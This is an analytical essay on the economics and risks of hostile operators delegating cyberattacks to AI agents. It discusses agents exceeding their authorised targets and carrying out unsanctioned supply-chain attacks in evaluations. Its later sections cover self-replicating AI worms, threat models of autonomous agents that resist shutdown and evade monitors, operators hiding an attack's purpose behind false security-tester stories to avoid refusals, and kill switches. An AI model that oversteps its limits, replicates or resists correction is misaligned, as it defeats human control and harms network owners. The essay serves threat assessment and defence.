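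The formula treats all failures as equally harmful, which is rarely true. An agent that finds nothing and leaves without a trace does the crew little harm. Suppose the list is worth 10 to the crew and an alarm loses it 90. If one agent gets the list 60% of the time, leaves quietly 35% of the time and sets off an alarm 5% of the time, the crew gains 6 and loses 4.5 on average. With a second agent that gets the list 85% of the time but sets off an alarm the other 15%, the crew gains 8.5 and loses 13.5. The crew should prefer the first agent because it usually leaves quietly when it fails to get the list.

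The formula compares delegating to an agent with doing nothing, but the crew could hire a thief instead. If success and failure are worth the same either way, the agent can be less reliable than the thief by up to the money it saves divided by L + V. When V is 10 and L is 90, a saving of 2 units makes up for 2 percentage points of reliability. For the mass thief, the same saving makes up for about 20 points. Saving money on labour is therefore a weak reason to delegate when failure would be very damaging.

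### How well the assumptions hold

The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar arithmetic to real agents in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord's model measures a task by how long it takes a person and assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of that time. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer. If it completes half of all two-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of four-hour tasks. Tasks it can complete 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it can complete half the time. For a 90% success rate they are about a seventh as long, and for 99% about a seventieth.

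The data came from METR, which gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve of success against the time that human experts need (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. It describes how difficult a task the agent can handle, not how long the agent takes, which is typically much less time than a person needs.

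*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, would predict an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, so GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks than the model implies.

One reason is that failures cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If failures were random, ten tries at a task the agent completes half the time would almost guarantee success. Because failures cluster, the crew may have targeted a firm whose network the agent can't handle, and then a hundred tries won't help. The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for AI.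 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes.

A hacking exercise by AISI tests the step-by-step arithmetic more directly. It simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network and would take a person about 20 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If every step were equally hard, three successes in ten would imply 96.3% reliability per step and an average of about 18 steps. The model got further than that, so the steps that stopped it probably came late in the exercise. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of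 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version finished six times out of ten. On the same assumption, that corresponds to 98.4% per step, so an improvement of about two percentage points doubled the success rate. Ten attempts are too few to put much weight on either comparison.

The assumption that a single error ruins the job is the least realistic. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced time horizons, attributes much of the improvement in models to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. An agent that makes an error in 2% of steps but repairs three out of four of them does as well as one that is 99.5% reliable at each step. But an agent can repair only errors that it notices and that are still reversible, so in the crew's job it could correct a mistyped command but not undo an alarm it had set off.

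### How current measurements apply

Time horizons have grown quickly, but the latest estimates are much less precise. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. Cheating later made METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol uncertain too. The rate of growth is more certain than the level. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take to do the tasks, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

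An adversary with only one chance would want to know the 99% horizon. METR doesn't publish one, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. On Ord's model, a 12-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to about four hours at 80% but only ten minutes at 99%. The GPT-5 figures suggest that even this estimate may be too high.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the maximum length of hacking tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate had been every eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the faster rate, a maximum length of one hour would grow to nearly six hours within a year.

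Real work is messier than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, reconstructed from general benchmark scores, with what OpenAI and Google report from their own staff's use of AI. Naam's ratios of 133 and 177 imply horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes for that work. The exact gap is uncertain, because the 26.7 hours are an extrapolation and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, but METR also finds that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

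Some hostile jobs may resemble METR's tests more closely than ordinary office work does. METR measures how long its tasks take skilled people who are new to the project, and an intruder is new to the victim's network too. Stealing a working password also has a clear measure of success, as METR's tasks do. The tests are a much poorer guide to an operation that depends on knowing an organisation well.

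### Four operations compared

The same agent can suit one kind of operation but not another. The table applies the six questions to four typical cases.

| | Mass credential theft | Long espionage | Sabotage limited to one target | Influence campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the operator check the result? | Yes, by logging in | Only with expert knowledge | The damage, yes; its limits, hardly | Views, yes; changed opinions, hardly |
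| Can the operator undo an error? | Seldom needs to | Not if the victim notices | Usually not | A deleted post may survive in copies |
| How many tries? | Thousands | One or a few | Usually one | Thousands of posts, but one network of accounts |
| Must it stay unnoticed? | Briefly | For months or years | Until the damage begins | The posts, no; the source, yes |
| How long is it? | Short, many times over | Very long | Long preparation, short attack | Long, in small pieces |
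| Does it need political or human judgement? | Little | A great deal | A great deal | A great deal |

Mass credential theft is the easiest operation to delegate. METR would count thousands of break-ins as a short task repeated many times, just as it counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An agent with a modest time horizon can therefore run such a campaign, and the operator can discard the failed attempts. This fits the criminal campaigns of autumn 2026, which ran with very little supervision.

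The price per attempt also matters more here than skill. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that one long run of a hacking exercise cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, the cheaper model could succeed one seventieth as often and still cost about the same per success, as long as failures have no other consequences. The $84 difference wouldn't matter to a spy with one target.

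For long espionage operations, the answers are almost the opposite. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that monitoring often leaves an attacker only one try at a given stage, so a model that needs several tries to succeed is capable but not reliable. But once the stolen documents are on the spy service's own computers, an agent can translate and sort them as often as necessary, and an analyst can check a sample. Errors there waste time and may cause the service to miss a document. A service could reasonably let agents do this work unattended while requiring approval for every action inside the victim's network.

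Sabotage limited to one target succeeds only if the agent disables the target and leaves everything else alone. If it has a 90% chance of doing each and the two are independent, the operation succeeds 81% of the time. The second condition is much harder to check, since the operator can see that one factory has stopped but would have to look everywhere else to be sure that nothing else had. Practicing on a copy of the factory's network helps only if the copy includes the connections the operator doesn't know about.

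Like mass theft, an influence campaign involves thousands of cheap attempts, but one mistake can expose much of the campaign because investigators who know about one account can often find the others. If each post has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing who is behind it, a campaign of 10,000 posts has a 63% chance of at least one such mistake. An operator might let agents draft posts freely but have a person decide what the campaign argues and when it pauses, for instance after a terrorist attack, when a routine joke could draw unwanted attention.

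### Speed, intensity and control

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that cyber operations often achieve less than people expect because speed, intensity and control trade off against one another. Intensity is how much damage an operation does, and control is how well the hackers govern the systems they have entered and the effects they cause. The trade-off exists because hackers rely on systems that someone else designed and runs. If they hurry, they have less time to learn how a system will react. A more intense effect requires access to more systems, or to better-protected ones, which takes time and gives the victim more chances to notice. To stay in control, hackers have to study the system and limit what they do to it.

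Maschmeyer's evidence comes from Russian operations against Ukraine. In December 2015, hackers who had spent months inside the networks of Ukrainian power companies cut power to more than 200,000 customers, but only for a few hours. The NotPetya malware did far more damage in June 2017, but the attackers had much less control over it. It entered through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread to companies around the world, including Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company. A White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion. A few operations from one conflict can't establish a general rule, though the reasoning doesn't depend on anything specific to Russia or Ukraine.

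Agents should make the trade-off less severe, because they can speed up the study that control depends on. An operator could spend some of the time saved on more rehearsal and checking, and still attack a little faster and with better control. Or the operator could check less and attack more targets. Criminals who attack many targets will probably choose to check less, since they need little control.

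However, Maschmeyer's control concerns the victim's systems, and an operator who delegates must also control the agent. Malware such as NotPetya may spread further than its makers want through the methods they wrote, and an agent can also choose a method its operator never considered. To keep sabotage within one target, the operator has to predict both how the victim's systems will react and how the agent will respond. Approval points help the operator control the agent, but they slow the operation.

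### How much error each adversary can afford

The loss L in the break-even formula includes only harm to the operator, so delegation can be worthwhile for a criminal even when it does enormous harm to the victims. The same mistake also harms some adversaries far more than others.

Criminals who attack many victims can usually tolerate the most errors. A gang that depends on a government's protection is a partial exception, because it needs an agent that reliably recognises which country a company belongs to. This can be difficult when the company is a multinational with shared servers.

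A contractor may accept much more risk than its client would. Suppose a successful operation is worth 10 to both the contractor and the state that hired it. If the operation fails, the contractor loses 10 because it loses the contract, while the state loses 90 because it faces a diplomatic crisis. The contractor will use any agent that succeeds more than 50% of the time, but the state would want a success rate above 90%. A contract that made the contractor share the state's losses would narrow this gap, but a small company can't cover the losses from a diplomatic crisis.

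Intelligence services can often tolerate an operation that finds nothing, but not one that is noticed. A single exposure may end a small terrorist group, so it can tolerate few errors in any task that involves members' names, money or locations, though many more in drafting propaganda. An influence campaign's tolerance for exposure depends on its purpose. A campaign that pretends to be a local citizens' movement fails once people know who runs it, whereas one that aims to spread general distrust may lose little.

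These tolerances can change. A state at war may accept errors it would have avoided in peacetime, because relations with the enemy can hardly get worse. An adversary that expects to lose everything soon has a small L for almost any operation, so it may delegate to agents it wouldn't otherwise trust.

Careful organisations also face what Dotterrer and colleagues call the control deficit, an expanding gap between what agents can do and the means of using them responsibly. Its four parts are technical weaknesses, operators' lack of trust, missing rules, and the risk of escalation from tools that serve both attack and defence. These parts reinforce one another. If officers can't explain or predict an agent's behaviour, they delay using it. Without that experience, their organisation can't write sensible rules, and any it does write may be too strict or too loose. Dotterrer and colleagues wrote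 mainly with the American military in mind, but a hostile intelligence service has similar reasons to hesitate.

Criminals can escape much of this cycle by experimenting on their victims. After a thousand low-stakes attempts, an operator learns fairly quickly what an agent can do, but much less about rare mistakes or harm that the operator never sees. A spy service that copied the criminals' agents because of their track record would be relying on experience from jobs with a very different L.

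### What the operator doesn't tell the agent

Hostile operators such as GTG-1002 often hide a job's purpose from the agent doing it, to avoid refusals and leave less evidence. But an agent needs to know the purpose to judge which errors are serious.

Imagine that the theft crew's agent has two ways to reach the client list. The fast way gets the list 70% of the time and sets off an alarm the other 30%. The slow way gets it 40% of the time and sets off an alarm 2% of the time. The list is worth 10 in either case. If the crew plans to sell it quietly, an alarm costs 90, and the results on average are:

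- fast: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 90 = −20
- slow: 0.4 × 10 − 0.02 × 90 = 2.2

If the crew plans to extort the firm, the penalty for an alarm might be only 1, because the firm will hear about the theft anyway. The fast way is then worth 6.7 and the slow way just under 4. The slow way becomes the better choice when the penalty passes about 10.7. The agent can't find the penalty anywhere on the firm's network, so it could choose wrongly even if it estimated all four probabilities perfectly.

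Giving an agent a false purpose can be worse for the operator than giving it none. Many operators claim to be authorised security testers. An agent that believes this may act as a tester would. It might keep detailed notes for the firm it thinks it is testing, avoid copying real customers' data, and treat an alarm as a useful finding. These would be good decisions in a real test, but they would ruin an attempt to steal the data.

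The crew can replace the missing purpose with rules, such as "don't set off an alarm before Friday". But each rule reveals some of the purpose, since an honest tester rarely cares what day an alarm goes off. So the crew has to choose between an agent that understands the job and one that knows little about the crime.

A crew using an open-weight model without safety training can explain everything to the agent, and the only risk is that someone seizes the agent's record. But some operators can't fully explain the purpose of an operation. An intelligence officer may not know how much embarrassment a minister would accept in return for a particular document, and the minister may not have decided. A human officer can notice that the question has become sensitive and ask, but an agent would need to know enough about the politics to realise that it should ask.

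### Would better models remove these limits?

The best evidence that they will is AISI's December 2026 test. It used a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier exercises and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The network's design had gone through threat modelling and a security review, as a well-run company's would (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and took five hours according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had been testing only that summer, never succeeded.

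This result makes part of the case for caution out of date. Dotterrer and colleagues, citing models up to GPT-5.2 Codex, doubted that agents could sustain a long, multi-stage attack. The two Astra models did so repeatedly and without human help. An operator whose main worry was that the agent would get stuck halfway now has a good reason to delegate more.

However, the conditions favoured the agents. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, there were no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the agents more access at the start than AISI had intended. With nobody responding, an alarm does little or nothing to hinder the agent, but it is the worst outcome for a crew that wants to sell the list quietly. Twelve successes are also too few to show that an agent exceeds the crew's 90% threshold, because an agent that succeeds exactly 90% of the time would pass all 12 runs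 in 28% of such tests. To be 95% confident, testers would need 29 successes in a row, under conditions like those of the real job.

An agent that is good at breaking into networks isn't necessarily good at staying hidden. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting weaknesses, up from 85%. On evasion it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. The first two scores matter most for mass theft, but a spy would care at least as much about evasion. A new training method could raise the evasion score quickly, so it is better evidence about current agents than about the limits of future ones.

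Newer models might also keep to their limits better, which would help an operator with a narrow target. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. But in simulations that AISI published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (the software that other systems depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be right because the tests present different opportunities to overstep, so an operator can't assume that a model that behaved well in one will behave well in the other.

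Progress has been slower on work that requires judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's measurements and concludes that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of the newly added tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is probably because training relies on automatic checks, which suit code and mathematics better than a research direction. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two best, on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets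 for its employees.

None of these tests covers the judgement that hostile operations require. Dotterrer and colleagues list three skills that no benchmark they know of is designed to measure: weighing a result against the risk of attribution, keeping a long campaign secret, and deciding when a target is worth revealing a valuable tool. An adversary would have to test these skills itself, but a practice network can't reproduce a foreign government's reaction.

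Even if models become excellent at all of this, skill mainly makes an agent more likely to achieve its goal. It doesn't reveal intentions the operator has withheld. A better model can guess more of them from context and may ask better questions. That could be enough for an ordinary theft, because most thieves want similar things. Guessing works less well when the operator is a state with unusual aims, or when the cover story is meant to mislead the agent.

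Intentions also change during an operation. The theft crew might plan on Monday to sell the list quietly, then decide on Wednesday to extort the firm. If nobody tells the agent, it will keep choosing the slow way to preserve secrecy that the crew no longer needs, and a more skilled agent would only do this better.

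## What happens if an operator loses control for good?

The theft crew could still call off an agent that was following an outdated plan. An operator loses control for good when the agent keeps running but will never again respond to orders or an off-switch. Nobody has confirmed such a case with an AI agent, but the makers of much simpler programs have lost control of them several times.

### Three programs that outran their makers

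On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that was meant to measure the size of the internet. It checked whether a computer already held a copy before installing another. Morris feared that administrators would make their computers falsely report a copy, so the program installed itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and the copies piled up until machines slowed to a halt. Within a day the program had reached thousands of computers, roughly a tenth of those on the internet. A friend of Morris posted instructions for stopping it, but the clogged network delayed the message.

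Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, was meant to wreck centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Its makers lost control of where it went, and it spread to about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran. But they largely kept control of what it did. It sabotaged only a particular arrangement of industrial controllers, so it did little harm elsewhere, and it had a built-in end date in June 2012.

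The makers of the NotPetya malware could not control it once they had released it. Russian military intelligence aimed it at Ukraine in June 2017, but it spread around the world. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall some 45,000 computers. Outsiders can't tell how much of this the attackers foresaw, or whether they minded.

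Each of these programs could do only what someone had written into it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this encoded logic and contrast it with generated logic, where a language model works out a new attack for each machine it meets. The difference matters most to defenders. NotPetya relied partly on a flaw that had been patched months earlier, and anyone who studied one copy knew what the others would do. In the WannaCry outbreak a month before NotPetya, a researcher halted most of the spread by registering a web address that the worm looked up before it ran. Copies of an adaptive agent can each behave differently, and if defenders close one way in, the copies may find another.

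However, an agent needs a language model to adapt, and most computers can't run a capable one, whereas the older worms ran on ordinary computers.

### From tool to threat actor

In March 2026 a group of policy researchers described the system that would worry them most, the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA). A HACCA could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months, at least as well as a group rated OC3 on RAND's scale. To keep running without human help, it would need computing power, money, and ways to coordinate its copies, resist detection and shutdown, and adapt when defences change.

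While a HACCA is under an operator's control, the operator could meet some of these needs. But each time people set up servers or revive a failed system, they risk leaving evidence of who they are. An adversary that wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to make the agent self-sufficient, and that self-sufficiency would also allow the agent to survive without the adversary.

The HACCA researchers describe three ways an operator could lose control of one of these agents. The agent may depart from its intended goal and resist correction, an opponent may take it over, or several agents may interact in ways that none of their operators foresaw. Misread goals, prompt injection and runaway loops already affect ordinary agents, and they would be harder to stop in a system that could keep itself running.

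The researchers argue that a lost HACCA would be a threat actor in its own right. Ordinary malware keeps repeating the same attack after its makers have gone, whereas a HACCA could choose new victims and react to police action. Governments rarely do as much damage as they could, because they fear retaliation and have their own interests to protect. A lost HACCA might not have these reasons to hold back. It might pursue money regardless of the harm it causes, or keep attacking a country long after the end of the war that prompted its mission.

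An agent could do this without rebelling. If the theft crew told it to collect client lists indefinitely and then went to prison, it might keep collecting them if it could pay its own expenses.

### Can agents copy themselves?

Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible" but gave autonomous replication a lower grade, "speculative". They based this grade on two 2025 studies. In one, a model copied itself to another machine in 70% of attempts, but the experimenters had given it access to that machine. The other tested the component skills separately and found that models fell short. Uuk and colleagues grade a property "speculative" when they have one weak result for it and one weak result against it, so the grade reflects conflicting evidence and is not an estimate of how likely replication is. Neither study covered the full chain, from acquiring resources to evading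 detection.

Two experiments from 2026 covered much more of this process. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a server, copy a model and its software onto it, and start the copy. They counted an attempt as successful if the copy answered requests. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts, Opus 4.5 in 16%, and Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, in 81%.

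The Claude models installed Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than copies of themselves, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights (the parameters that make up a model) on machines the agents couldn't reach. Qwen models could copy themselves, though less reliably. The best of them succeeded in 33% of attempts, and in one demonstration it spread from a machine in Canada to three others, in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

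That chain was a single successful run. A larger Qwen model completed the first step in 19% of attempts, the second in 9% and the third in 6%. If the steps were independent and the model had one try at each, it would complete all three about once in 1,000 attempts. A real system could try again, but only if nobody noticed the failures.

The targets were also easy. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and stored login details in places where real websites rarely keep them. The agents knew the address in advance. The larger model's files came to about 119 gigabytes, and few servers on the internet have processors that can run it. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines that are both powerful enough and vulnerable.

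Guan and colleagues tested how an AI worm would spread through an organisation by releasing one on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines for seven days. They repeated the experiment 15 times. On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and placed working copies on 20.4, or 62% of the network. It used a small open-weight model that fits on a single graphics processor. Only 44% of individual break-in attempts succeeded, and the failures were mostly due to faulty code written by the model, but other copies kept trying. The worm also read published warnings to exploit flaws disclosed after its model's training ended.

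The test conditions helped the worm here too. Every machine had at least one weakness, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers supplied special tools for copying the worm and, in the main experiments, ran the model on a shared pool of processors. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a new machine in 69% of 32 attempts. The researchers deliberately left out anything that would help it hide.

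For that reason, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the experiment as stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation. It also notes that separating networks, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and patching would still interrupt the spread. Patching one flaw won't stop such a worm, but it does reduce the number of machines the worm can infect, so the Live Science headline *"You can't patch your way out of it"* goes too far.

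In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the earlier result "more a worm with a planner attached, not consciousness scaling". That description is fair, but a worm can do damage without a planner, as NotPetya did.

The experiments measured only whether agents can replicate when told to. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as models' success on replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This is reassuring about an AI company's own agents, but much less so about an adversary's, because the adversary can order its agents to replicate. The most plausible way to lose an agent for good may be to tell it to spread and then be unable to recall it.

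### Would a lost agent survive?

The HACCA researchers think early systems would be unlikely to escape for good. Such a system might fail to pay for its computing power and soon stop running. Its goals might also drift, which could make it more or less dangerous. Its former operator and everyone it attacked would also be trying to shut it down.

Whether a population of copies lasts depends on how many new copies each one makes, on average, before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists use the same number for diseases. Starting from 1,000 copies, an average of 0.9 leaves about 350 after ten generations, while an average of 1.1 leaves about 2,600. Defenders can therefore eliminate the population without finding every copy quickly, as long as they keep the average below one.

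Agents can replicate faster than defenders usually find them. Air and colleagues put one replication at 30 to 60 minutes and cite ten days as the typical time an organisation takes to detect an intruder. A copy that survived ten days would need to replicate only once in that time to replace itself. The scarcity of suitable machines helps defenders, and companies that rent out computing power could make such machines scarcer by checking more carefully who their customers are.

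If a population of copies did establish itself, the HACCA researchers expect that constant pressure could keep it small. They compare the copies to "roaches of the internet", a nuisance that overruns unprotected machines but doesn't take over. They add that even this may overstate the problem if computing power is scarce or other agents compete for it. Removing the last copies would be much harder. Large networks of hijacked computers have survived for years despite police action, and copies in several countries could outlast any one government's raid.

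Two developments could upset this balance. First, a lost system probably couldn't afford to train a leading model from scratch, but a much cheaper way to keep learning could let it improve faster than defenders do. Second, a government or militia could shelter it in return for money, as militias in Myanmar shelter scam centres. The researchers call the second possibility highly speculative. The system would have to negotiate very well, would probably need people to act for it, and would have to withstand attempts by major powers to destroy or seize it.

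### When could such a system exist?

The HACCA researchers' rough estimate was 2028 to 2030, based on when agents' 50% time horizons would reach a month of work, which they counted as 192 hours. For software tasks, going from the current horizon of 6.57 hours to 192 hours requires log₂(192 / 6.57), or about 4.9, doublings.

They used METR's software measurements as a proxy for skills such as running servers, and AISI's measurements for hacking. Both organisations have since published faster growth rates. Air and colleagues cite a METR figure of about four months per doubling, and AISI's February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months. The table's last two columns apply these rates to the original starting points.

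| Skill | Starting point | Doublings needed | Original rate | Original date | Newer rate | Date at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 6 h 34 min, December 2025 | 4.9 | 7 months | Late 2028 | 4 months | Summer 2027 |
| Hacking | 1 h 20 min, mid-2025 | 7.2 | 8 months | Spring 2030 | 4.7 months | Spring 2028 |

The newer rates make the window one to two years earlier, but they don't make the method more reliable. AISI's faster rate comes from tasks that models complete 80% of the time, so it only roughly matches the starting point. The dates also depend on the target. If a HACCA had to complete month-long software tasks 80% of the time, the starting point would be 55 minutes and the date at METR's newer rate would be summer 2028. If it had to manage six months of work instead of one, the dates in the last column would be about a year later.

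A HACCA also needs all its abilities at once, so it can't exist until the slowest of them has developed. Hacking may no longer be the slowest, since OpenAI's two Astra models have broken into AISI's hardest practice network, although that network had no active defenders. Nobody has a comparable trend for staying hidden for months, coordinating many copies against an opponent, or earning enough to keep running. A HACCA's attacking abilities could therefore arrive well before 2028, but the date for a self-sustaining HACCA is still largely a guess.

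### A short accident with nuclear weapons

An agent could do its worst damage within hours, even if its operator loses control only temporarily. Suppose a state sends an agent into a rival's military supply network during a crisis, and the agent moves into a system that also carries warnings of missile attacks. The rival finds the intruder there and fears that a first strike is coming. Even if the sender regains control of the agent that evening, the rival might already have acted on that fear.

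The HACCA researchers don't expect agents to make governments more willing to start a war. Decades of hacking between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, and no state treated NotPetya as grounds for war. After an attack on banks or hospitals, leaders have time to talk. A state that deliberately disables a power grid has probably already accepted the risk of fighting.

Nuclear systems leave much less time. A Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, and American leaders would have to confirm the launch and decide how to respond before it arrived. Nuclear and conventional forces also share some satellites, networks and software, so an attack meant for one can disrupt the other.

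Agents could raise the danger because their behaviour is harder to predict than that of ordinary malware, and because they make operations cheaper, which will probably lead to more operations. If each operation against a military network had a one in 10,000 chance of disturbing a nuclear system, the annual risk would be about 1% with 100 operations a year and about 18% with 2,000.

The real chance may be far smaller. American commanders have called the cyber threat to their current nuclear command systems "fairly minimal", because much of the equipment is old and poorly connected, but modernisation will connect more of it. The risk is probably greatest with attackers who know little about the other side's systems, including most criminals and many states.

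The sender would also struggle to explain the accident. It would have to admit that it had sent the agent, and then persuade a frightened rival that the agent was no longer under its control. In late 2024 the Kremlin said that a special line for defusing crises with Washington was not in use.

Even a hostile state has a strong reason to keep its agents away from nuclear command, because it would be among the victims of a mistake. The HACCA researchers propose that governments promise not to use autonomous agents against nuclear command systems, hospitals or power grids. A state may well keep the promise about nuclear command out of self-interest but break the one about hospitals and power grids. Neither promise would bind a criminal group, or terrorists who hoped for a war.

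### Finding an agent that nobody directs

Nobody can stop a lost agent without first noticing it. *Signals in the Noise*, which draws on interviews with 14 specialists, lists twelve kinds of observable trace. The most promising is traffic to the companies that host AI models, because an agent using a hosted model must contact the host at every step, and only a few companies host the best models. The specialists also recommended looking for agents that do far more than a task requires, or that apply state-level skill to trivial tasks.

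These methods work better for legitimate organisations than for adversaries. Users of ordinary assistants post strange conversations online, and public bodies publish their purchases. A criminal group does neither, and if it uses a local model, its victims may be the only people who notice anything.

Even a victim who noticed the agent might not realise that its operator had lost control of it, because an escaped agent can look identical from outside to one that is quietly obeying orders. The operator is best placed to tell the difference, but may not know for certain either. Guan and colleagues couldn't rely on their worm's logs, because the worm could change its own code, so they inspected the machines directly, which an adversary can't easily do with its victims' machines.

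The HACCA paper proposes that governments and companies share reports of agents behaving strangely. To take part, an adversary would have to admit to a crime or a spying operation. A state might still warn others privately if its agent threatened its own banks or a close ally. A gang would more likely delete its files and hope that nobody traced the agent back to it.

### Stopping it

Stuxnet's end date is the simplest kind of built-in stop. It needs no contact with the operator and works even if everyone has forgotten the program. An end date is less dependable in an AI agent, which may be able to rewrite its own software and might remove the date if it interfered with the task.

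The HACCA paper suggests two other mechanisms. One is a hidden trigger that only the operator knows. The other is a second AI system that travels with the agent, watches it for tampering or odd behaviour, and shuts it down if necessary. Both have to resist the agent, which was built to overcome security measures, and any opponent who wants to use them. The operator also has to send the trigger without being identified. The paper acknowledges that many of these methods are immature or untested.

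One recommendation is that automatic stops err on the side of shutting down, but false alarms could then end a spying operation early. If a monitor had a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, an operation would have only about a 40% chance of lasting 90 days. An intelligence service that had spent a year getting into a network would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

Still, a state has good reasons to want some way to stop its agent. NotPetya reached Russia's own state oil company, and an agent that kept attacking after a ceasefire could restart a war. A contractor has less reason to want one, unless its client insists, because most of the diplomatic damage would fall on the client.

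Criminals adopt safeguards that protect themselves. Several Russian-speaking ransomware groups wrote their programs to avoid computers set to Russian or related languages, presumably to stay out of trouble at home. A gang might similarly limit which countries an agent may attack or how much money it may spend. But the gang has little reason to pay for a mechanism that only protects strangers. If an agent kept breaking into shops after delivering the stolen card numbers, the gang might not even try to stop it.

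### Who approves, and who answers for it?

The HACCA paper proposes requiring a president or minister to approve high-risk attacks, based on a written risk assessment and with oversight by a legislative committee. This gives the decision to someone who has to consider the whole country's losses, not only the success of one mission. But approval comes before launch, and the agent makes many of its choices afterwards, so a minister can limit the targets and duration but can't review each step.

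Authoritarian governments may want senior approval too, because their leaders don't like surprises from their own services. But they have less reason to put that approval in writing, because a signed order is evidence of responsibility, and a state that uses hackers for deniability doesn't want to leave such evidence. Approval also doesn't guarantee caution, since a leader who expects to lose power may accept risks that a career officer would refuse.

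Losing control of a program does not necessarily protect its operator from conviction. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended his worm to cause damage, but in 1991 an American appeals court held that the intention to enter computers without permission was enough. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. A criminal who deliberately sent an agent into other people's computers would find it similarly difficult to use the loss of control as a defence, at least under that court's reading of the law.

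Laws on making such tools vary. Britain criminalizes developing malware for criminal use, while US law on distributing it is less clear. Proving intent becomes harder when an agent, months after release, does something its developer never considered.

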